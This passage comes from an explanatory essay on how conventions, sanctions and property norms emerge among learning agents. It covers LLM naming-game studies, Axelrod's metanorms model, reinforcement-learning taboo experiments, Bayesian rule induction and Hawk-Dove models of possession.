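The most surprising result is that the Llama 3.1 population drifted from Q to M with no committed agents. Every agent's record contained only successes with Q, and choosing M would have meant a loss of 50 instead of a gain of 100. Agents that only maximised their points would have stayed with Q, so a theoretical equilibrium of the game need not be stable for the agents that play it.

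### When group size settles the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, wanted to study populations too large to run with live model calls. They kept the payoffs and the five-round memory but used only two words per game, which limits an agent to 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. With ten words, there would be about ten billion. They presented each memory to four models, including GPT-4o, and recorded the probability of each word. Simulated agents then drew their words from these probabilities, called an extracted policy, without consulting the model again.

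Flint and colleagues checked the method against live runs and found close agreement. The method assumes that an agent carries only the five-round record from one round to the next, so such a table would not describe an agent that keeps its own notes.

The experiments used eleven pairs of words, most of them from a benchmark for social stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents had and sometimes created one where they had none. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The convention could also depend on the model. Single agents of all four models behaved almost identically when choosing between "her" and "his", but populations based on two of the models settled on "her" and populations based on the other two settled on "his".

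Which convention wins is more predictable in larger groups. As GPT-4o populations grew, the share that settled on "African" over "White" rose from 63 percent to 72, 98 and then 100 percent. Above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was two agents for one word pair in Llama and around 10,000 for one in Qwen.

To explain this, Flint and colleagues describe an infinitely large population by an equation:

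dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term counts the agents that leave state k, and the second counts those that enter it. The equation is deterministic, so a population that starts with empty memories always follows the same path. Agreement on the losing word is unstable for some word pairs, and for others it is stable but a population that starts with empty memories never reaches it. In a few cases, such as "old" and "young" with Llama, large populations did not agree on a word.

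Anagnou and Salge count Ashery and colleagues' result as a norm, although it only weakly passes their test of multiple equilibria because of the collective bias. In populations above Flint and colleagues' threshold, a convention fails that test and counts as social scaffolding instead. Under Anagnou and Salge's definition, the same word could therefore be a norm among 100 agents but not among 100,000, even if each agent treated it the same way.

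### Chance against bias

A small group can settle on a convention by pure luck. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery*, ran live naming games in which GPT-4o agents had to call something "Dog" or "Cat". Either word could win in a group of eight agents, but "Cat" won every time in a group of 800.

In Tanaka's model, each agent holds a probability for each word. The speaker draws one word at random and says it, and the listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that word. Suppose every agent starts at 50–50 and α is 0.2. If the speaker happens to say "Dog", the listener moves to 60–40 and is more likely to say "Dog" itself. The tie breaks because the speaker passes on only one word; if it could pass on its full 50–50 split, the listener's probabilities would not change. Tanaka calls this movement memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which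 a gene spreads by luck and not because it is useful.

That one message raises the average probability of "Dog" by 1.25 percentage points in a group of eight, but by only about 0.01 points in a group of 800. In a large group, the random pushes mostly cancel out before they can decide the outcome, but a slight bias pushes the same way every time, so it accumulates and determines the winner. Chance has more influence when agents adapt faster, and the bias has more influence when each message carries several draws.

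Drift is also slow in large groups. In Tanaka's model, a tenfold larger population with no bias needs about a hundred times as many interactions to agree, or ten times as many per agent. Ashery and colleagues' larger populations took about as many rounds as their smaller ones, which suggests that something stronger than drift led them to agree, such as a bias or the habit of keeping a name that had just succeeded.

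Tanaka's agents converged even though they received no points for matching. This complicates the claim that the payoffs maintain the convention in Ashery and colleagues' version. Anagnou and Salge accept that claim because the agents in that version can affect each other's scores. But if models copy what they have just seen even when no points depend on it, the convention might survive without the scores. Removing the points from a population that had already agreed would test this directly.

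De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) also gave agents no rewards in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. They ran up to 150 live agents on three small open models. Each listener answered yes or no to adding the speaker's word to its list, and after a yes both agents discarded all their other words. The populations nearly always agreed on one word, except when Phi-3 ran at the lowest temperature, which makes a model's output least random. Those agents answered no to about a quarter of the words already on their lists, built up lists of 30 or more words, and had not agreed after 175,000 interactions. Higher temperatures helped the Phi-3 agents agree sooner but slowed the Llama agents.

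### Who meets whom

In the experiments described so far, any two agents in a population could meet. *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) extended the social learning model to agents with a restricted set of partners. Two studies from 2026 also restrict partners, but with language models.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 live agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks. Each agent had three neighbours, chose among ten letters, and had a memory of two, five or ten rounds. In networks with tight clusters or a more centralised shape, several letters often survived side by side, and a longer memory made agents settle into this disagreement sooner. In the more evenly connected networks, a longer memory made agents take longer to settle.

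Because of the payoffs, neighbouring clusters can keep different conventions. If an agent meets three neighbours equally often, two inside its cluster that use M and one outside that uses Q, it averages 50 points by using M and zero by using Q. It therefore does best to stay with M, even if most of the population uses Q. Agents that linked different parts of a network coordinated less successfully than others.

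Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under the first, an agent predicts its partner's next choice from past partners' choices and picks the best response. Under the second, it picks whatever has earned it the most so far. If an agent has played M twice and met Q both times, it would expect 100 points from Q under the first rule. Under the second, it would expect to lose 50 points with M and to get 0 with Q or any other untried letter. The first rule described the agents' choices well, so they behaved more as if they were predicting their partners' choices than as if they were repeating whatever had earned them the most.

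Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, reused the policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. When each agent had four neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long as in a fully mixed population. The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he", where populations of 100,000 agents settled on "she" in every run when fully mixed, but on "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

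The network had a larger effect on how easily a minority could overturn a convention. On the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, the median minority needed was 16 percent of agents when they were placed at random, 35 percent when they were in the least connected positions, and 3 percent when they were in the hubs, the most connected positions. For most of the models, a minority could also overturn a convention more easily in a population on a network than in a fully mixed one.

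These percentages come from experiments with stored policies, and nobody has confirmed them with live populations of that size. The live experiments are much smaller. Both kinds of experiment used models well behind those of late 2026, so the exact thresholds are a poor guide to current agents. There is much better evidence that a population of learners can reach a convention without a leader, since this holds in live runs with several model families and different instructions.

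### A loss that wrongs nobody

Once a population goes by the files, an agent that goes by the clock leaves itself and its partner 150 points worse off, because each loses 50 points instead of gaining 100. But nothing in the game gives the partner grounds for complaint, just as B had none when A was first to take the free processor. The committed agents in the tipping experiments imposed this loss round after round, and the others could only keep their own name or change it. They could not demand that a committed agent conform, and they had no claim to waive. On the control and demand theories, the committed agents owed them no duty. On the interest theory, the partner's interest in the points might determine to whom a duty was owed, but only if there was a duty.

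Driving is only an apparent counterexample, because drivers already have a duty not to endanger others. Someone who drives on the wrong side of the road does wrong the people she endangers, but the convention only determines which side that duty requires her to use. There is no such prior duty to choose M over Q, and general agreement on M doesn't create one.

A convention cannot keep the shared disk clear either, because an agent gains by leaving its files there. A rule against leaving them will last only if other agents penalize those that break it.

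## How sanctions sustain duties among learning agents

If an agent that clears up the shared disk deducts 2 points from a partner that doesn't, clearing up can be worthwhile, provided the punisher loses nothing by making the deduction. Usually it does lose something, because it has to notice the leftover files, find out who left them and spend time on the penalty. Suppose it loses half a point. With a partner that leaves its files behind, an agent that clears up and punishes then scores −0.5, while an agent that clears up and doesn't punish scores 0. Both score 3 with a partner that clears up. The lenient agent therefore never does worse than the punisher, and it does better whenever a partner leaves files behind.

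As lenient agents spread, penalties become rarer. If everyone clears up and a share q of them would punish, a newcomer that leaves its files averages 4 − 2q points, compared with 3 for clearing up. Leaving the files therefore scores higher once fewer than half the agents would punish. Agents that clear up without punishing free-ride on the punishers, just as agents that leave their files free-ride on those that clear up. Social scientists call this a second-order dilemma.

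### Boldness and vengefulness

The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled this dilemma in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Twenty simulated agents each get a chance to defect, for example by cheating in an exam. A defector gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. For each opportunity, the program draws a new probability S, between 0 and 1, that each of the other agents will see a defection. The agent knows S before it decides whether to defect. Any agent that sees a defection may punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

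An agent's strategy consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, its boldness and its vengefulness. It defects if its boldness is higher than S, the chance that any given agent will see the defection, and it punishes a defection it sees with a probability equal to its vengefulness. After four rounds, agents whose scores are at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Offspring copy their parent's strategy, and small random mutations alter some of the copies. The population learns in the sense that successful strategies spread, though no individual agent learns.

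Suppose the other 19 agents all have vengefulness V. On average, 19SV of them will see a defection and punish it, so the defector expects to lose 9 × 19SV = 171SV points. Selection compares agents with each other, so what the others lose matters too. Each of them loses 1 point from the defection and an average of 2SV from punishing it. A defector therefore gets ahead of the rest if

3 − 171SV > −1 − 2SV, which simplifies to SV < 4/169.

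If agents punish every defection they see, an agent gains by defecting only when S, the chance of being seen, is below about 2.4 percent. If they punish a tenth of the defections they see, that threshold rises to about 24 percent. If V, the share of seen defections they punish, is below 2.4 percent, an agent gains by defecting even when every defection is seen.

Vengefulness falls because punishers lose points relative to the other agents. Each punishment takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the defector. Averaged over the 19 agents other than the punisher, the defector's loss is only 0.47 points, so the punisher falls about 1.5 points behind their average. (In a group of five or fewer, it would get ahead.) If all agents have a boldness of 0.5, each sees an average of 2.4 defections per round. An agent that punishes them all loses 4.75 points per round, while one that ignores them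 loses nothing and is just as well protected by others' punishments. Agents that ignore defections multiply, so defecting becomes safer and boldness rises.

Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed his conclusion and found that the only stable state has every agent fully bold and none vengeful.

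### Punishing those who look away

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm that requires members to punish those who fail to punish violations. If an agent sees a defection and lets it pass, each of the 18 remaining agents has the same probability S of noticing and may then punish that agent. The punished agent loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. An agent's vengefulness determines how likely it is to punish in both cases.

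An agent that looks away now expects to lose 18 × 9 × SV = 162SV points, while one that punishes the defector loses 2. When everyone is fully vengeful and S is 10 percent, the expected loss from looking away is 16.2 points, so the agent does better to punish. In all five of Axelrod's runs with this metanorm, the agents ended up vengeful and rarely defected.

Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but when they ran the simulation for longer, the norm usually collapsed. The metanorm works only when violations are visible, and once boldness is very low, the few remaining defections are those that hardly anyone could see. If S is 1 percent, looking away loses an agent 1.6 points on average, while punishing loses it 2. Lenient agents then become more common, which makes looking away even safer and eventually makes defecting safe too. There may also be long stretches without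 any defection. Vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score during these, so it can drift downwards by chance until the next defector goes unpunished.

The same reasoning explains why, surprisingly, the norm held in almost every run when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10. Agents defected a little more often and at slightly higher risk of being seen, so bystanders who failed to punish them got caught, and vengefulness stayed high.

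Galan and Izquierdo found that two other changes made the norm collapse quickly. The first was to divide by ten both the penalties for looking away and the points an agent loses by imposing them. In Axelrod's model, an agent can receive as many as 342 of these penalties in one round, losing 3,078 points, while the temptation is worth only 3. Galan and Izquierdo considered the smaller penalties more realistic because people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble as much at colleagues who stay silent. The second change was to choose parents by comparing random pairs of agents. Axelrod's argument gives no reason to prefer his selection rule to this one.

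The metanorm also relies on the assumption that each agent punishes lenient bystanders as readily as it punishes defectors. If the two tendencies could vary separately, agents that punished only defectors would avoid the loss of payoff from punishing bystanders, and the same dilemma would arise over that punishment. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. In the model, therefore, metanorms can delay a collapse, but whether they prevent it depends on details that Axelrod chose for convenience.

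### A poisonous berry and a harmless one

Axelrod's agents can recognise a defection and punish it from the start, but a reinforcement learner has to learn to do both. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied this in a small grid world where eight agents at a time gather berries of 24 colours. Each berry is normally worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, the berries that agent eats become worth only 1 point each. The agents see only coloured pixels and eat many other berries before the poison takes effect, so it is very hard for them to learn which berry caused the loss.

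Agents can also fire a beam that takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from its target. Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three sets of rules. The first had no taboo. The second made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others, but not to itself, and anyone who hit a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15. The third added a taboo on one harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule", with the same mark and the same reward for punishing.

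The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and their learning then followed a fixed order. They first learned not to shoot unmarked agents, since doing so only lost them points, and then got better at hitting marked ones. They started to avoid the forbidden berry only after punishment had become reliable, because until then eating it had rarely brought any immediate loss. The taboo thus replaced a slow and confusing signal with a quick one, so an agent could benefit from the rule without connecting the berry with the poison.

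Populations with two taboos learned to avoid the poisonous berry better than those with one. An agent eating at random breaks a taboo twice as often when there are two, so the others get twice as much practice at recognising a mark and aiming the beam. The mark looks the same for both taboos, so they can use the same skill to enforce both. Later in training, the populations with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. They also punished more accurately. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into shooting unmarked agents, but none with two did.

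Enforcing a silly rule also loses the group 20 points for each correct punishment and 55 for each mistaken one, and punishing someone for eating a harmless berry prevents no poisoning. The two-taboo populations earned more in total only in the middle of training. Their advantage tended to be larger when the poison took longer to work or there were more colours to tell apart, though not consistently.

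In an earlier simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found that silly rules also give members of a group more chances to see whether its rules are still being enforced, which helps them decide whether to stay. In both cases the extra rule keeps enforcement in use, which nothing did for Axelrod's agents when defections became rare.

However, the berry world doesn't solve the second-order dilemma, because the environment determines which berries are forbidden, marks the offenders and rewards those who punish them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show how the rules could emerge. Their experiment is about how agents learn to enforce and obey an existing rule.

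### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave their agents no ready-made rule. In one of their games, agents replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the field is mostly one colour. Half the agents get double points for red berries and half for green, so they favour different colours, and each would prefer eating to planting. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey after it eats, so the others can spot those that aren't planting.

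Agents can zap each other. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards takes away 10 of its points. Whenever one agent could zap another, the program broadcasts a record of what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues count zapping as disapproval and not zapping as approval. They compare these records to a shared database of drivers honking at each other, which a driver new to a city could use to learn the local customs.

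Each agent trains a classifier on the record. This is a neural network that takes a scene and estimates the probability that a member of the group would punish the agent in it. The designers also give each agent a private reward for punishing in line with the estimate:

- a bonus of α for zapping an agent when the estimated probability is at least 0.5
- a penalty of β for zapping when it is below 0.5
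- nothing for holding fire

In the main experiments, β was twice α. An agent earns the bonus for zapping a grey agent if its classifier gives that agent a 0.7 chance of being zapped, but incurs the penalty for zapping a green agent if the classifier gives it a 0.2 chance.

A small chance difference in punishment can grow into a norm this way. Early in training, the agents zap more or less at random. If they zap grey agents slightly more often than red ones, the classifiers learn the difference, and the private reward then makes agents zap grey ones even more. Planting red becomes safest, so more agents plant it. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

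On average, groups of these agents converged on one colour that covered over half the field, and they earned more than groups of ordinary reinforcement learners. They did not zap more often, so the gain came from whom they zapped. In a second game, where apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution, the agents zapped more in total but also earned more as a group.

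The norms were arbitrary. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because they happened to start planting it and punishing agents that didn't. This fits a result cited by Anagnou and Salge. In 1992, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson found that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences.

Rare violations may also have been a problem in this experiment. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the pollution game, earnings rose sharply early on and then fell. They could not establish why, but one explanation they offer is that once agents stop misbehaving, the classifier no longer receives examples of misbehaviour and loses what it had learned about how the group treated it. The misbehaviour can then return. This would be a third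 version of the same weakness, in a system very different from Axelrod's.

Making the sanctions public also helped. Agents that learned only from the zaps they witnessed did better than ordinary learners, but worse than agents with access to the full record.

As in the berry world, the designers made sure that punishing didn't leave the punisher worse off, this time by building in a motive to punish instead of giving the punisher a payment taken from the offender. Vinitsky and colleagues cite research suggesting that people have such a motive, but their results don't explain how agents that care only about their own points would acquire one.

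### Inferring a rule from what others do

In these experiments, learning takes many millions of steps and depends on penalties. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) can learn a rule within a few hundred steps by watching others, without any punishment. They assume that the group shares some set of rules and infer which rules best explain its members' behavior.

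A rule takes one of two forms. A prohibition forbids an action with a certain effect, such as stepping onto a square that has apples on it and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30 percent polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Each agent begins with a probability for every candidate rule and updates it by Bayes' rule:

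P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

To calculate P(action | rule), the learner works out how valuable each available action would be to the observed agent, with and without the rule. It then assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of that action's value. A built-in penalty for breaking a rule lowers the value of forbidden actions.

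Suppose the learner gives the rule against taking apples from another's territory a probability of 5 percent. It watches an agent standing beside such an apple. Taking the apple is worth 2 to that agent and walking on is worth 1. If there is no rule, the probability that it walks on is

e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 2.72 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.27.

If there is a rule and breaking it costs 3, taking the apple is worth only −1, and the probability of walking on rises to

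e¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹) = 2.72 / (0.37 + 2.72) ≈ 0.88.

The agent walks on. The learner's new probability for the rule is

(0.88 × 0.05) / (0.88 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15.

One observation has tripled the learner's confidence in the rule. If four more agents walk past apples in the same way, the probability reaches 95 percent, the level at which Oldenburg and Tan count a rule as learned. If the next agent takes an apple, the probability drops to about 76 percent, and the learner treats the act as a probable violation of a rule that still holds.

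An agent gives evidence of a rule only when it passes up something it wants. If the agent valued the apple no more than walking on, the learner could infer much less from seeing the agent leave it.

Oldenburg and Tan placed one learner among three experienced agents that followed five rules, with 68 candidate rules to consider. After 300 steps the learner had on average accepted 83 percent of the rules in force. Its average confidence in the obligation for farmers to pay the cleaner reached only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay it and often failed, and the learner took these failures as evidence that there was no such rule.

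Only about a third of the rules the learner had accepted by the end were in force. Some of the others overlapped with real ones, since an agent that must act when pollution exceeds 30 percent will also act when it exceeds 40. Others were regularities that the learner mistook for norms. For example, the experienced agents cleaned the river often, so it rarely became very dirty, and the learner concluded that moving about was forbidden when pollution was above 55 percent.

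Further experiments tested whether rules survive in a population of six agents when a novice replaces each one that dies. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the population forgot its obligations even with lifetimes of 600 steps. An obligation applied to only two of the six agents, so a novice had only one other agent to learn it from. Agents also reconsidered which rules to follow every ten steps, so they abandoned long tasks halfway through.

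Three agents that started without any shared rules converged on some, though many served no purpose. Once an agent believes in a rule, it obeys it whether or not it is useful, and other agents take its obedience as evidence for the rule. Oldenburg and Tan expect agents to develop better rules if they are more selective about which ones they obey.

### Language models that give, punish and cheat

Several groups tested language models on similar dilemmas in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the comparisons between them are out of date, but the experiments still show what happens when agents can put a strategy into words.

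In a donor game, a gift is worth more to the recipient than to the giver, so everyone does better if everyone gives, but each player keeps more by not giving. Anagnou and Salge describe a version by Vallinder and Hughes in which 12 copies of one model played for 12 rounds. Each copy wrote its strategy as a single sentence. After each game, the more successful half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their strategies. Over ten generations, giving increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o, and populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. Runs of the same model also differed, which Vallinder and Hughes attribute to small differences at the start.

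When the agents could give up resources to punish others, Claude punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than before. Gemini punished so much that its populations lost resources. Any penalty that uses up resources carries this risk. In Axelrod's game, each punishment destroys 11 points, and the group gets them back only if the punishment deters enough defections.

Horiguchi and colleagues had language-model agents play Axelrod's metanorms game, and described boldness and vengefulness to each agent as personality traits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that such agents can form metanorms purely through conversation. In some conditions the agents came to punish those who let cheating pass. But when the prompts made all the agents very bold and very vengeful, almost everyone cheated in two of the ten runs,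 and agents that punished cheating were punished for it. Horiguchi and colleagues think the other agents saw punishing cheaters as "behavior that disrupted order".

In those two runs, the sanctions that could have enforced a norm against cheating protected the cheats instead. If the pattern was stable, it might count as a norm under Anagnou and Salge's definition, since members penalised those who departed from it. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and the prompts had made the agents unusually aggressive. But the outcome is consistent with Boyd and Richerson's result and with the fields of blue berries.

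Piedrahita and colleagues used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits all of them. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, contributed far less than some models without that training, which kept contributing a lot. The prompt explained the payoffs but did not tell the agents to maximise them. A player that works through the payoffs carefully will notice that it gains by letting others contribute, so better reasoning may have led these models to free-ride. If so, more capable models won't necessarily be more cooperative, though the training that goes with greater capability could make them more or less cooperative.

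In all three studies, the agents may be repeating a norm they have read about instead of forming one, a difficulty that van Duijn and colleagues describe as a thin line between emergence and retrieval. A model's training data contains many descriptions of people sharing, cheating and punishing, and very probably discussions of Axelrod's game. In the donor game and the metanorms game, the experimenters also built in the stakes by making an agent's score decide whether its strategy survived. Someone could test for retrieval by giving the agents an unfamiliar game where the useful norm is one that people don't have, and checking whether the agents still find it.

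### Penalties, predictions and rules

Köster's agents learn which actions lose them points, Vinitsky's also learn to predict what the group will punish, and Oldenburg and Tan's learn rules that they represent separately from any penalty. Treating something as a duty seems to require more than avoiding a penalty. A driver who brakes only in front of speed cameras, for example, is only avoiding a fine, and would speed if the cameras were switched off.

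Nobody has reported switching off the beams in a trained population of Köster's agents. The agents would presumably keep avoiding the forbidden berries for a while, since their habits are stored in their networks. But they do not distinguish a forbidden berry from one that simply brings less reward. If they continued to learn, they would eventually eat the harmless berry, find that nothing happened and add it to their diet. They would probably go back to the poisonous one too, because populations without a taboo never learned to avoid it.

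Vinitsky's agents are a less obvious case because their classifiers sort behaviour into what the group disapproves of and what it accepts, which sounds like a judgment of right and wrong. But the private reward covers only punishing others. An agent plants the approved colour because it loses points when others zap it. If being zapped no longer lost it points, it could idle while still zapping other idlers, enforcing a standard that it didn't treat as binding on its own conduct.

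The classifier also cannot represent the group as wrong, whereas a person can believe she has a duty that everyone around her is ignoring. The classifier learns from what the group punishes, so if the group began to zap agents for planting the approved colour while the classifier was still training, it would learn to predict those zaps.

Oldenburg and Tan's agents come closest. They obey without the threat of punishment, and they can recognise a breach, because a single stolen apple lowers their confidence in the rule without destroying it. A motive that someone else instilled can still be a motive to do one's duty. The agents' motive may seem artificial because the designers subtract points for each violation, but people don't choose their upbringing either. Whether a penalty can ever amount to blame, and not just conditioning, is a separate question from whether an agent needs penalties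 to comply.

A better objection is that the agent treats the penalty for breaking the rule as something to weigh against the gain. In the example above, breaking the rule loses the agent 3 points, so stealing an apple worth 5 points more than walking on would leave it 2 points ahead. People also break promises when enough is at stake, but they usually think they then owe an apology or some compensation. The agent that takes the apple loses its 3 points and owes nothing more. Oldenburg and Tan's format could probably express a further obligation, for instance to return an apple within 20 steps of taking one. An agent that learned and kept such a rule would be treating the original prohibition more as a duty than as a penalty to weigh against gains.

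A learner can mistakenly treat something as a duty. The learner that stood still whenever the river was very dirty had the same kind of belief, and the same built-in motive, as it had for the real rules, but no one in the group was following such a rule or expected the learner to follow one.

These agents also have no way to represent whom a duty is owed to. The farmer's obligation mentions the cleaner, but the cleaner can't release the farmer from it or demand payment when it is late. If the farmer fails to pay, every agent that knows the rule has the same reason to record a violation, and the cleaner has no special standing to complain. Similarly, under the prohibition on taking apples, an agent can't give a neighbour permission to pick apples in its territory.

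## How respect for possession can arise without law

A rule against taking apples from another agent's territory makes sense only if agents already have territories. Ownership is the best-studied example of a right that might arise from behaviour alone. Long before the simulations, the philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740) that people first learned to leave each other's possessions alone and only then formed the ideas of property, right and obligation.

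### Property as a convention

Hume distinguishes three kinds of goods. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of another person's mind, and someone who injures another's body gains none of its strength. Possessions are less secure, because they keep their value when they change hands and there are never enough to go round. People also care most about themselves and those close to them. Hume thinks their first moral feelings share this bias and so can't correct it.

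The remedy is a convention under which people leave each other in possession of what they have acquired. Each person has a selfish reason to comply as long as the others do, because all of them gain more from living in a society than from grabbing what they can. The convention doesn't require promises, just as two men in Hume's example can row a boat together without promising each other anything. The rule develops slowly, as people repeatedly suffer the consequences of breaking it and come to expect restraint from each other. They have no use for such a rule when a good is as plentiful as air or water.

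On this account, anyone who explains the origin of property by saying that people respected each other's rights assumes what needs explaining. Waldron (2020) observes in *Notes to Property and Ownership* that social philosophers often treat the account as their model of a convention, and cites Lewis's book as an example.

In *Property*, the economist Robert Sugden (2005) asks whether Hume could be right that self-enforcing rules of property can evolve, without formal law, among individuals who care only about their own interests. He answers using a model that biologists built for contests between animals. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti explain in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (2020) that the model also fits people if utility replaces biological fitness and learning replaces natural selection. Crawford (2022) quotes the lesson Sugden draws from the study of conventions, that "a society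 can be ordered without anyone ordering it".

### Hawks and Doves

Suppose the company withdraws its rule about files, and A and B both want the processor for the same hour. Having it is worth 4. An agent can play Hawk, restarting its own job and killing the other's until one of them gives up, or play Dove, backing off as soon as the other insists. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the 4 or losing 6 in wasted work, so each averages (4 − 6)/2 = −1. A Hawk takes the processor from a Dove without a fight. When two Doves meet, one of them backs off at random, so each averages 2. The table gives the payoff to the agent in the left-hand column.

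| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

Neither strategy can take over completely. Among Hawks, a lone Dove gets 0 while the others get −1, and among Doves, a lone Hawk gets 4 while the others get 2. If a share p of the population plays Hawk, the average payoffs are:

- Hawk: −p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 5p
- Dove: 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

These are equal when p is 2/3. Hawks spread when p is below 2/3, because they then score more than Doves, and decline when it is above. The population therefore settles at two thirds Hawks, where every agent averages 2/3 of a point. If all of them played Dove, they would average 2. The difference comes from fighting, since four in nine encounters are between two Hawks and each of those destroys 6 points.

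### Fight if owner, yield if not

Now let the agents notice which of them already has the processor. An agent follows the possession rule if it plays Hawk when it is the owner and Dove when it is the intruder. "Owner" here means only the agent that got there first. Assume that each agent is the owner in half its encounters and that owning gives no advantage in a fight. In a population that follows the possession rule, a newcomer would do as follows:

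| Newcomer's strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession rule | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always Hawk | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Always Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The rule of respecting possession is evolutionarily stable because it earns more against itself than either alternative earns against it. A population that follows the rule also averages three times the payoff of the mixed population, because nobody fights.

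This norm seems to avoid the second-order dilemma that Axelrod's agents could not solve without a further norm to keep punishers punishing. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, counts that as an advantage of the model. Defending its possession is in an owner's own interest when the intruder backs down, because the owner gets 4 points instead of 2. Against an intruder that fights, however, the owner loses a point on average by resisting and nothing by yielding. Standing firm is therefore the better policy only while fewer than two thirds of intruders would fight.

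Yee recounts an experiment on swallowtail butterflies in which ownership seemed to matter more than strength. Males occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and an intruder usually retreats after a brief contest. The biologist Larry Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in a dark room on its days off. After a couple of weeks, each chased away every intruder. When Gilbert released both on the same day, they fought for many minutes and injured each other seriously, as two agents would if each followed the possession rule and believed it was the owner. Gilbert never published the study because a virus wiped out his butterflies before he finished.

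Agents are rarely owners exactly half the time, so Yee's Possessor strategy replaces the half with f, the share of encounters in which an agent expects to be the owner. With the payoffs above, a Possessor among Possessors averages 4f, an invading Hawk 5f − 1 and an invading Dove 2f. The Possessor does best at every f between 0 and 1. If f is 10 percent, the three averages are 0.4, −0.5 and 0.2. Respect for possession can therefore be stable even when most agents seldom own anything.

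Respect for possession stops being stable once the prize is worth more than the harm a fight does. If the processor were worth 8, a fight would yield (8 − 6)/2 = 1 on average, and an intruder would do better to fight than to back off. Respect may also fail among agents that always lose out. Fabbri and colleagues report the biologist Alan Grafen's argument that such agents eventually have no incentive to keep to the convention, which he called the desperado effect. The simple model doesn't capture this effect because it treats getting nothing as neutral, whereas an animal without a territory may leave no offspring.

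### The reverse rule

Agents could just as well follow the opposite rule, under which the owner yields and the intruder takes over. The calculation is the same with the roles exchanged. Agents that follow this reverse rule earn 2 against each other, while an invading Hawk earns 1.5 and an invading Dove earns 1. An agent that follows the possession rule among them earns only 0.5, because it fights every time it is the owner and shares at random when it is the intruder.

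If a share b of the agents follow the possession rule and the rest follow its reverse, those who follow the possession rule earn 0.5 + 1.5b and the others earn 2 − 1.5b. The rule that more than half the agents use does better, so the choice between them is a coordination problem, like the choice between two names. The payoffs can't explain why one rule would be more common.

Yet among animals the possession rule is far more common. A survey cited by Fabbri and colleagues found it in 84 species and the reverse rule in one. Yee describes a social spider that follows the reverse rule. A spider driven from its web may dart into a neighbour's. The neighbour then runs into another spider's web instead of expelling the intruder, so displacing one spider can set off a chain of moves.

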